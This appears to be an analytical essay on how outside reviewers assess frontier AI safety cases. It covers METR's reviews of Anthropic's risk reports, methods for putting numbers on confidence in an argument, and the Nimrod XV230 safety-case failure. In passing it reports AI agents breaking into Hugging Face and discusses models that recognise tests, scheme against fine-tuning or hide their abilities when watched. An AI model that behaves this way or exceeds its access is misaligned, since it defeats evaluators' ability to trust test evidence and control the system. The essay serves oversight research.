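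Few labs could now argue that their strongest models are unable to cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrett and colleagues describe two alternatives to an inability argument. In both, the developer accepts that the system could cause harm, then argues either that its safeguards prevent the harm (a control argument) or that it can trust the system not to cause it (a trustworthiness argument).

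### The review, step by step

Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors review the developer's case and don't build it again themselves, although they may commission their own analyses. A reviewer of the cyber argument could work in this order:

1. **Check that the claim matches the decision.** "Deploying" might mean a public release, but a lab's staff may have been using the model for months by then. If the decision is about use inside the company, a case about the public release doesn't answer the question. The reviewer should also ask what "unacceptable" means and who decided.

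2. **Check the logic.** Suppose for the moment that all the evidence is correct. Does the top claim follow? One gap to look for is a known kind of attack that used to take too much work to be worthwhile. It isn't novel, so it belongs under subclaim 1, but tests that record only whether an attack succeeds won't show that the model has made it cheap.

3. **Test the evidence.** Ask for every run and the exact conditions, not only the results in the report. Then repeat a few tests, preferably the ones on which the argument depends most.

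4. **Search for defeaters.** Barrett and colleagues recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers", whose job is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. It helps if these people write down their doubts before they read the developer's answers.

5. **Record what remains unresolved.** For each open doubt, note what would follow if it were right, what evidence would settle it, and who has agreed to accept it in the meantime.

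6. **Write the verdict and its conditions.** Say separately whether the claim seems true and whether the case establishes it, as METR did when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but not its evidence. The conditions should name the version of the model, the uses that the verdict covers, and the events that would reopen it, such as a new set of tools or a serious incident.

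A reviewer who finds a serious fault in step 1 or 2 should send the case back before spending weeks on the tests.

### Logic and challenge before numbers

Assurance 2.0 allows for probabilities, but they don't determine when a safety case is good enough, even though executives would often prefer a single figure for how confident they can be in it. Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have considered every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may stay open if the decision would be the same even if they proved correct.

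Reviewers therefore have to challenge the argument and check that it is sound before they put a number on their confidence in it. If a lab has forgotten to cover internal use of its models, 99% confidence in each of its other claims doesn't make up for the omission. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, though they thought trying could improve the safety case.

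In Assurance 2.0, subclaims should also entail the claim above them. If they only "strongly suggest" it, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is wrong or that a subclaim is missing.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how demanding this is. It sets out eight numbered claims about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is in effect a side-claim that the company has thought of the important dangers. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, deliberately harmful training experiments, the current models' training, and tests of those models. Each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

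Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. One limitation stated in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the evidence from test results and possibly from experience with earlier models, since much of what a company knows about its old models also comes from tests. A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would ask Anthropic to add and defend a subclaim that the four lines of evidence are sufficiently independent.

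### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the best public examples of this work at an AI lab, although they don't follow Assurance 2.0. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It published one review of the February version and another of Anthropic's March revision. METR did the same for the report on automated research, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is a sensible safeguard, because otherwise a lab could use the reviewer's comments to improve its argument and have only the improved version judged.

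METR criticized the survey used as evidence in that report, and also found a gap in the report's logic. Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't fully automate research. METR objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this speedup could also contribute to the danger.

By November, METR had much better evidence on that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power,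 staff numbers and the use of AI. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

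The assessment also shows why a measurement needs interpretation before it supports a useful claim. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of their extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

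METR also found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

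The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

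A public scorecard could not have shown this. It would rightly have given Anthropic credit for publishing a long report, giving a rough size for the speed-up and allowing an outside review. But public documents did not include the private wording or the scores of unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much harder to believe.

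### What readers had to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted material, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but can't check it, and METR accepted that they would have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

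Readers have some reasons to trust METR's review of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny says that METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked the member's work. But before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A reviewer that needs a lab's goodwill to do the next review isn't fully independent, even if it is unpaid.

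Anthropic has since offered better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Dmytro Sizov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

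Reviewers' access still varies from one review to another, so it is worth checking before relying on a verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* five days after the announcement but worked under the old terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but could not independently check its facts.

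### A case for a whole lab

A safety case for a model covers one system, for stated uses, at a particular time. An excellent one may still provide no evidence about the lab's next model, or even about the same model with new tools. Someone judging the lab needs to know how it will handle future systems.

British offshore law partly deals with this by requiring operators to show in their safety cases that their management system is adequate, as well as the equipment. An AI lab could do the same. Its top claim might be that over the next year it will not train, use or release any model whose risk exceeds an agreed limit. The case would need at least these subclaims:

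| What the lab would have to claim | Evidence a reviewer could ask for | A doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises a dangerous model in time | Dates of each test, first internal use and release | Did staff use the model widely before the tests were finished? |
| Its safeguards keep working | Monitoring records and unannounced checks | Would it have noticed Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap sooner? |
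| Decision-makers get accurate results and act on them | Minutes, test reports and private interviews with staff | Has anyone overruled the safety advisers, and why? |
| It follows its rules when that is expensive | Records of delayed or cancelled launches | Will it weaken the rule if a competitor moves first? |

The reviewer, not the lab, should choose which past decisions to examine. Old safety cases are also useful evidence. If the lab's cases from two years ago missed problems that emerged later, the reviewer should be more skeptical of its current ones.

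METR's acceleration assessment looked at Anthropic as a company, but it addressed only one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. No lab seems to have published a full safety case for its practices. Such a case would be much harder to write than one for a single model, because the top claim depends on how people will behave under pressure.

The two kinds of case are also becoming harder to separate. In the cyber example, the claim that a model can't help attackers "even absent safeguards" hardly depends on who runs the lab. Once a model is capable enough to help them, the lab has to argue that its filters work, that someone is watching the alerts, and that this person can shut the system down. To accept that argument, a reviewer has to judge the organisation as well.

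## Whether confidence in a safety argument can be given as a number

After a review, someone has to decide how far to trust the safety case, and a figure such as "95% confident" is quicker to read than a list of open doubts. The figure is a degree of belief, so two competent people can read the same evidence and give different numbers. An assessor who is 95% confident in a claim thinks there is a 5% chance that it is false.

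### Confidence in a claim about risk

A claim in a safety case can itself contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with a reviewer's confidence in the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. (The case is unfinished and doesn't argue that the agent is safe to deploy yet.) A reviewer might be 95% confident in that claim, meaning that the argument leaves them 95% sure the agent's risk is that low.

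Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety argument to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine turn out wrong one time in twenty, we can be 95% confident in the next one. A forecaster builds up that record within months, but a lab writes few safety cases. Three months without an incident would also be very little evidence of whether RobotCorp's true risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

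A decision-maker needs both numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them like this:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if the argument is wrong

Suppose the reviewer thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if RobotCorp's argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006. That is roughly 1 in 1,700, six times the risk in the claim, and most of it comes from the 5% doubt. If RobotCorp strengthened its claim to 1 in a million and the reviewer's doubt stayed the same, the overall risk would fall only to about 1 in 2,000. At that point, improving the argument would do more good than claiming a smaller risk.

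### The product and the sum of doubts

A full safety case contains too many claims for anyone to judge the top one directly. Assessors can instead estimate their confidence in the lowest-level claims and use those estimates to calculate confidence in the claims above them. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 originally offered two simple rules for this calculation.

Take three subclaims that must all be true, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

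The **product rule** multiplies the confidence in each subclaim. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. If A being true doesn't change the probability of B, the two are independent, and the second factor is just the probability of B. For three independent subclaims, confidence in the parent claim is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 61%.

The **sum of doubts** adds up the doubt in each subclaim, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Here the doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%. The parent claim loses its support if at least one subclaim is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the three doubts, because the sum double-counts any situation in which two subclaims are false. Doubt in the parent is therefore at most 45%, and confidence is at least 55%. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the rule gives a minimum confidence of zero.

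Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but only the product rule needs it. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a valid minimum for confidence whether or not the subclaims are independent.

### Why 95% needs 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of a cyber safety case. The claim was that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim relied on monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within the next five days, and the company to switch off the model within one day after that.

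The calculation has seven inputs. Three are the assessor's confidence in each stage, given the evidence for it. Three more are confidence in side-claims about that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. The last is confidence that the stages follow one another without delay. With invented inputs between 60% and 90%, multiplication gave an overall confidence of 17%, and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

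They then worked backwards to find the inputs that would give 95% overall. If all seven have the same value *p*:

- By the product rule, *p*^7 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927.
- By the sum of doubts, 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929.

Either way, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. That means expecting to be wrong about once in 140 judgments, and one of the judgments is whether executives would switch off a profitable model. A full safety case has many more components. If it had 100, each would need 99.95% confidence, and confidences of 99.3% in each would multiply to just under 50%.

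The rules also penalise thoroughness. A developer who splits one vague claim into ten precise ones makes the argument easier to check, but each of the ten adds some doubt, so the argument may well get a lower number. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

The numbers were more useful for deciding what to work on. One doubt about the seven-day claim was that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. Another was that commercial pressure might stop the company from following its shutdown procedure. By the product rule, answering the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Those gains are also calculated from invented inputs, so a team should check whether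 the order of the two doubts changes under other reasonable guesses.

### A panel of language models

Somebody still has to supply the inputs, and Barrett and colleagues wanted to use a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. They didn't have the time or contacts to recruit people, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

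As a validation test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions dated from after 1 December 2023 and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that events it gave, say, a 70% chance came closer to happening 70% of the time. It did better even though the forecasters had access to more recent news.

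This result is less impressive than it sounds. If 40 of the 100 answers were yes, a panel that said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell which answers were yes. Barrett and colleagues also selected the questions themselves, and they call the result preliminary. The panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). That finding deserves a follow-up, because if it holds up, the spread of answers would be worth reporting along with the average.

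They then asked the panel how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber safety case was to prove justified. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. When the researchers ran the whole process ten times, the standard deviation for each doubt was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and fifty copies of one model overlook the same things, whatever job titles they are given. The seven similar estimates were for quite different problems, from undisclosed cyberattacks to biased evaluators, so the panel may hardly have distinguished between them. It also seems unwise to rely on a language model to judge whether language models scheme.

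Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and may forecast better. But forecasts on Metaculus can be checked when the questions resolve, while a forecast about whether executives would shut down a model can't be checked until a shutdown is needed. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from AI.

### Strong evidence can hide a missing piece

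Researchers have proposed much more elaborate calculations than the product and the sum of doubts. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one claim depends on others. Six used theories that separate disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it, and one used weighted averages. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see if the answers still made sense.

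Graydon and Holloway found that nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. The other three can't be counted as passing, because two came without a worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit this kind of test.

Most worryingly, they found that in six methods, strong evidence in one place could mask missing or contrary evidence in another. To see how this can happen with simple averaging, suppose a safety case gives equal weight to 21 hazards, and the lab has dealt fully with 20 of them and done nothing about the last. The average is 20 ÷ 21, or 95%. If the last hazard is help with biological weapons, an executive who sees only the 95% could unknowingly approve a model with no safeguards against it.

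Graydon and Holloway's own example also had 21 hazards. One method scored the case at 0.801 out of 1 when there was good evidence for all of them. They then supposed that an engineer had entered the wrong premises into the software that proved one hazard impossible, so the proof showed nothing. The score fell only to 0.765. In another version, operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than its limit allowed, and the score was 0.777. The method would have accepted the case in all three versions.

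They also merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives 0.555. Their objection still holds, because how somebody lists the hazards shouldn't change how safe the system looks.

Other methods produced stranger results. In one, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that its hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. Another could give very high confidence to a hazard log that one hopelessly incompetent engineer had written and another had checked, because it considered whether information about the engineers' competence was available, but not what that information showed.

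### What 31 students could show

Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical test. For one, the inventors gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and then asked whether the method would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen said yes, but they had no data on its accuracy.

Cyra and Górski, who invented the other method, ran an experiment with 31 master's students in information technology. After a two-hour lecture, each student judged the conclusions of five simple arguments on a scale of verbal ratings. When students judged the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on the scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 steps, which is only slightly more.

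Graydon and Holloway call these results encouraging but see two main problems. Cyra and Górski used the same student answers to set the method's parameters and to test it. The students may also have judged differently from professionals, and nobody established that their judgments were right. At most, the experiment suggests that a formula can imitate how beginners combine a few simple pieces of evidence. It does not justify approving a safety-critical system because of the formula's output.

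Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantifying confidence in a safety argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners from their professional networks. They most commonly gained confidence through peer review, searching for defeaters and checklists. By Barrett and colleagues' count, thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities.

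### Formulas that follow the argument

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their two simple rules for general use. Both produce very low numbers and take hardly any account of how the argument works. Their new method uses a different formula for each way in which subclaims can support a parent claim. The table applies the formulas to the same three confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%:

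| How the subclaims support the parent | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61% |
| Each stage depends on the ones before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk, here 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 86.5% |
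| They all address the same doubts | The highest of the three | 90% |
| They are independent lines of evidence for the same thing | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 99.7% |

For dependent stages, the 0.89 and 0.95 are confidence in the later stages if the earlier ones succeed.

The choice of formula therefore affects the result more here than any plausible change in the inputs would. A developer who wants a high number will prefer the formula in the last row, so before looking at the result, a reviewer should ask why the developer chose that formula.

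Bloomfield and Rushby work through the last row using software that should contain no unreachable code, which is leftover code that never runs in normal use but could cause trouble if a fault activated it. The developer is 95% confident that there is none from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The claim is wrong only if both methods missed the problem. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

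The method then multiplies this 99.5% by confidence in a side-claim that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and more favourable evidence shouldn't reduce confidence. The formula in effect treats the claim as false whenever the evidence isn't independent. By Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for overlapping evidence, confidence would still be at least 95% in that case, so a better estimate is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99%.

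Independence is hard to establish for AI. A lab might support a claim that its model can't find new software vulnerabilities with formal tests and with months of use by its own staff. If the model hides its abilities whenever there are signs that it is being watched, both kinds of evidence could fail together. For two subclaims at 49% each, the formula gives a 74% chance that at least one is true if they are independent, but without independence the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

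The new formulas don't help the argument about taking a model offline within seven days. Its stages depend on each other, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying is exactly right in that case. Each component of the argument therefore still has to reach 99.3%.

### Do the new formulas answer NASA's objections?

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, aren't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that Assurance 2.0 reviewers check the logic and look for defeaters before they calculate anything. Reviewers would see that the lab had done nothing about one of 21 hazards and reject the claim that it had dealt with them all, so they would never calculate an average.

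This is a good answer for a glaring omission, but the reviewers have to find the problem without help from the formula. If they missed the wrong premises in the proof software, they would pass the argument and then give that hazard a high number too.

The reply is also weaker when reviewers accept a subclaim with some hesitation. Suppose they are 99% confident about 20 hazards and 60% confident about one. The average is 97%, which looks excellent, but the product is 49%, compared with 81% if all 21 were at 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the old rules as a warning of such cases, and an assessor who uses averages should follow that advice. Listing the lowest individual figures would also work, and needs no formula.

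Graydon and Holloway also objected that dividing a claim differently can change the average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a partition should follow natural divisions. Their weighted formula is a better defence, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original subclaim's weight. But the weights are supposed to represent each part's share of the risk, and AI has no accident record from which to estimate that.

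They do fix the method that barely reacted to an incomplete hazard list. Multiplying by confidence in the list lowers the 90% to 0.09% when that confidence is 0.1%. They answer several of the counterexamples, but they haven't tested whether real assessors get trustworthy numbers from the new method, which is the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for.

They also show how numbers can help even when nobody believes the exact values. In one example, they modelled a testing process using probabilities they described as "plucked from the air". In the model, incorrect software passed its tests 33% of the time, largely because the standard for judging test results was unreliable. When they added a requirement that the specification be easy to test against, this fell to 13%. Confidence in software that had passed rose only from 99.5% to 99.85%, so anyone watching that figure alone would have missed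 most of the improvement. An AI lab could model the automated graders that mark its safety tests in a similar way.

### "Fair chance" and the O-rings

Bloomfield and Rushby give one example of harm from expressing confidence in words and another of harm from expressing it in numbers. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, advisers said it had a "fair chance", which people understood differently. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets would perform in the cold, but managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

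A percentage would have shown the planners of the invasion what their advisers meant, though it wouldn't have made the advice correct. The shuttle managers had numbers but needed to take the engineers' reasons more seriously. Bloomfield and Rushby spend only a few sentences on the two cases, and both disasters had other causes, so the cases can't show whether words or numbers mislead people more often. But they show that numbers and reasons prevent different mistakes, which is a good reason to ask reviewers for both.

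AI safety reports contain many vague expressions of probability, such as the "very unlikely" in Anthropic's claim about unknown misalignment. One reader may take that to mean one chance in ten and another one in a thousand, and the two might make opposite decisions about a release.

### What to ask reviewers for

An outside body should ask each reviewer how confident they are in each main claim, as a figure, and what their biggest reason for doubt is. The reviewers should write down their answers before they compare notes. If one says 95% and another says 60%, they have found a disagreement that might not have been visible in two favourable essays, and they can look for its cause. The published verdict should include the range of figures.

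For example, a reviewer might write: "I think there is a 20% chance that this model could help an experienced group carry out a serious cyberattack. Most of my doubt is about the tests, because scores were still rising when the testers ran out of time." An executive can learn from this how worried to be and what to fund next. The reviewer also gives the 20% chance that the safety claim is false rather than the 80% chance that it is true. Barrett and colleagues recommend this because people tend to accept more risk when they hear the favourable figure.

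A single calculated figure for the whole case is much harder to justify, as is a rule that a model may be released at 95% confidence. The result depends too much on guessed inputs and the choice of formula, and a pass mark would give developers a reason to adjust both. Bloomfield and Rushby see more use for calculated figures in comparing two versions of an argument, or in deciding how much evidence is enough for a system that poses less risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that for the most dangerous models, it may be clear without any calculation that the lab should make the greatest possible effort.

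## How written safety arguments fail or mislead, and how to notice

Whether reviewers state their confidence in words or in numbers, they depend on the safety case being accurate. The safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, contained basic errors about the aircraft, and both organisations that were supposed to check it signed it off. After a fatal accident, an independent review worked out how this had happened.

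### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The crew sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, explains that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it broke out in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

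Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led *The Nimrod Review* (2009) for the British government and concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and entered a compartment, where it touched a very hot air duct. The design flaws behind this dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that let the fuel out and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed, so a search for broken parts wouldn't have revealed the danger. Finding it required someone to think about how working parts could combine to cause a fire, which is the purpose of a safety case.

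The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ended in 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up after the review, lists some of the errors:

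| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
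| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |
| No mention of overflowing fuel reaching the compartment | Fuel had overflowed during earlier refuelling, and could get back into the fuselage |

The estimate for leaks was far too low. Taken as a rate per aircraft, it would fit 30 leaks a year only if the fleet flew 30 million hours a year, which would require about 3,400 Nimrods in the air at all times.

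An engineer or crew member who worked on the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The only place to read all of it was a computer terminal at a BAE site.

### Deception and complacency

BAE's engineers left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard that probably destroyed RAF Nimrod XV230 was in both groups. BAE gamed the handover of its work in 2004. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't tell them how many hazards were still open. BAE's reply, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's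 *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, was that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", which doesn't address what it told its customer.

The deception worked only because the people receiving the reports didn't read them properly. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and didn't check BAE's work carefully. It later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and doesn't accuse the project team or QinetiQ of hiding anything. Even when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, the people responsible didn't treat it as a warning.

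Deception and complacency call for different remedies. A direct question such as "How many hazards are still open?" would have forced BAE to disclose the number or lie outright. But it would not have revealed that the fire suppression system did not exist. The review treats that mistake as one of many errors of fact, and somebody had to look at the aircraft to find it.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The ministry had extensive paperwork stating that the Nimrod was safe, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave argues that such safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

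### Faults to look for in a lab's risk report

The review lists twelve faults that were common in military safety cases. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "Risk Cases", and wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Most of the faults could just as easily occur in an AI lab's risk report:

| Fault | Remedy in the review | What to check at a lab |
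|---|---|---|
| The document is too long, sometimes so that it looks impressive | Make it succinct | Can a reader find the main claims and the largest doubts in the first few pages? |
| The language is obscure | Make it easy to understand | Can an engineer from another team explain the argument after reading it once? |
| Trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | Make it proportionate | How much of the report covers the dangers that could kill the most people? |
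| Consultants who hardly know the system write it | Write it in-house | Who drafted each part, and have they worked on the model or safeguard it describes? |
| Operators aren't involved | Give front-line staff a major role | Do the people who respond to a filter's alerts agree with the description of it? |
| It describes the system as designed | Revise it with experience in service | Does it cover the tools and permissions that the model has today? |
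| It assumes safety and argues backwards | Call it a "Risk Case" | Did writing it change any decision, or did the lab decide first? |
| It sits on a shelf | Make it accessible | When did someone last revise it, and what prompted the change? |

The last two checks are probably the most useful, because a lab can't easily pass them just by writing better reports. If eighteen months of work on a lab's risk reports hasn't delayed a launch, changed a safeguard or led to a new test, the reports may well be a formality.

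Writing the report in-house is a more awkward remedy for AI labs than it was for the RAF. The RAF's own crews were at risk when they flew the Nimrod, so it had a strong interest in getting the answer right. A lab builds the model, operates it and makes money from it. Its staff should write the report because they know the most about the model, but somebody else has to review it.

Many of the faults predated 2009. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which began reporting in 2001. One inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom assessed whether the safety case itself was adequate.

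These problems continued after 2009. The Military Aviation Authority has found that safety cases are too often just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim.

Even a short, non-technical document can mislead an inspector. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, describes a butcher whose written hygiene plan contained false statements and a promise to cool meat faster than is physically possible. The plan also left out the handling of bought-in products, which then caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The officers who inspected the shop hadn't noticed any of these faults.

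### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

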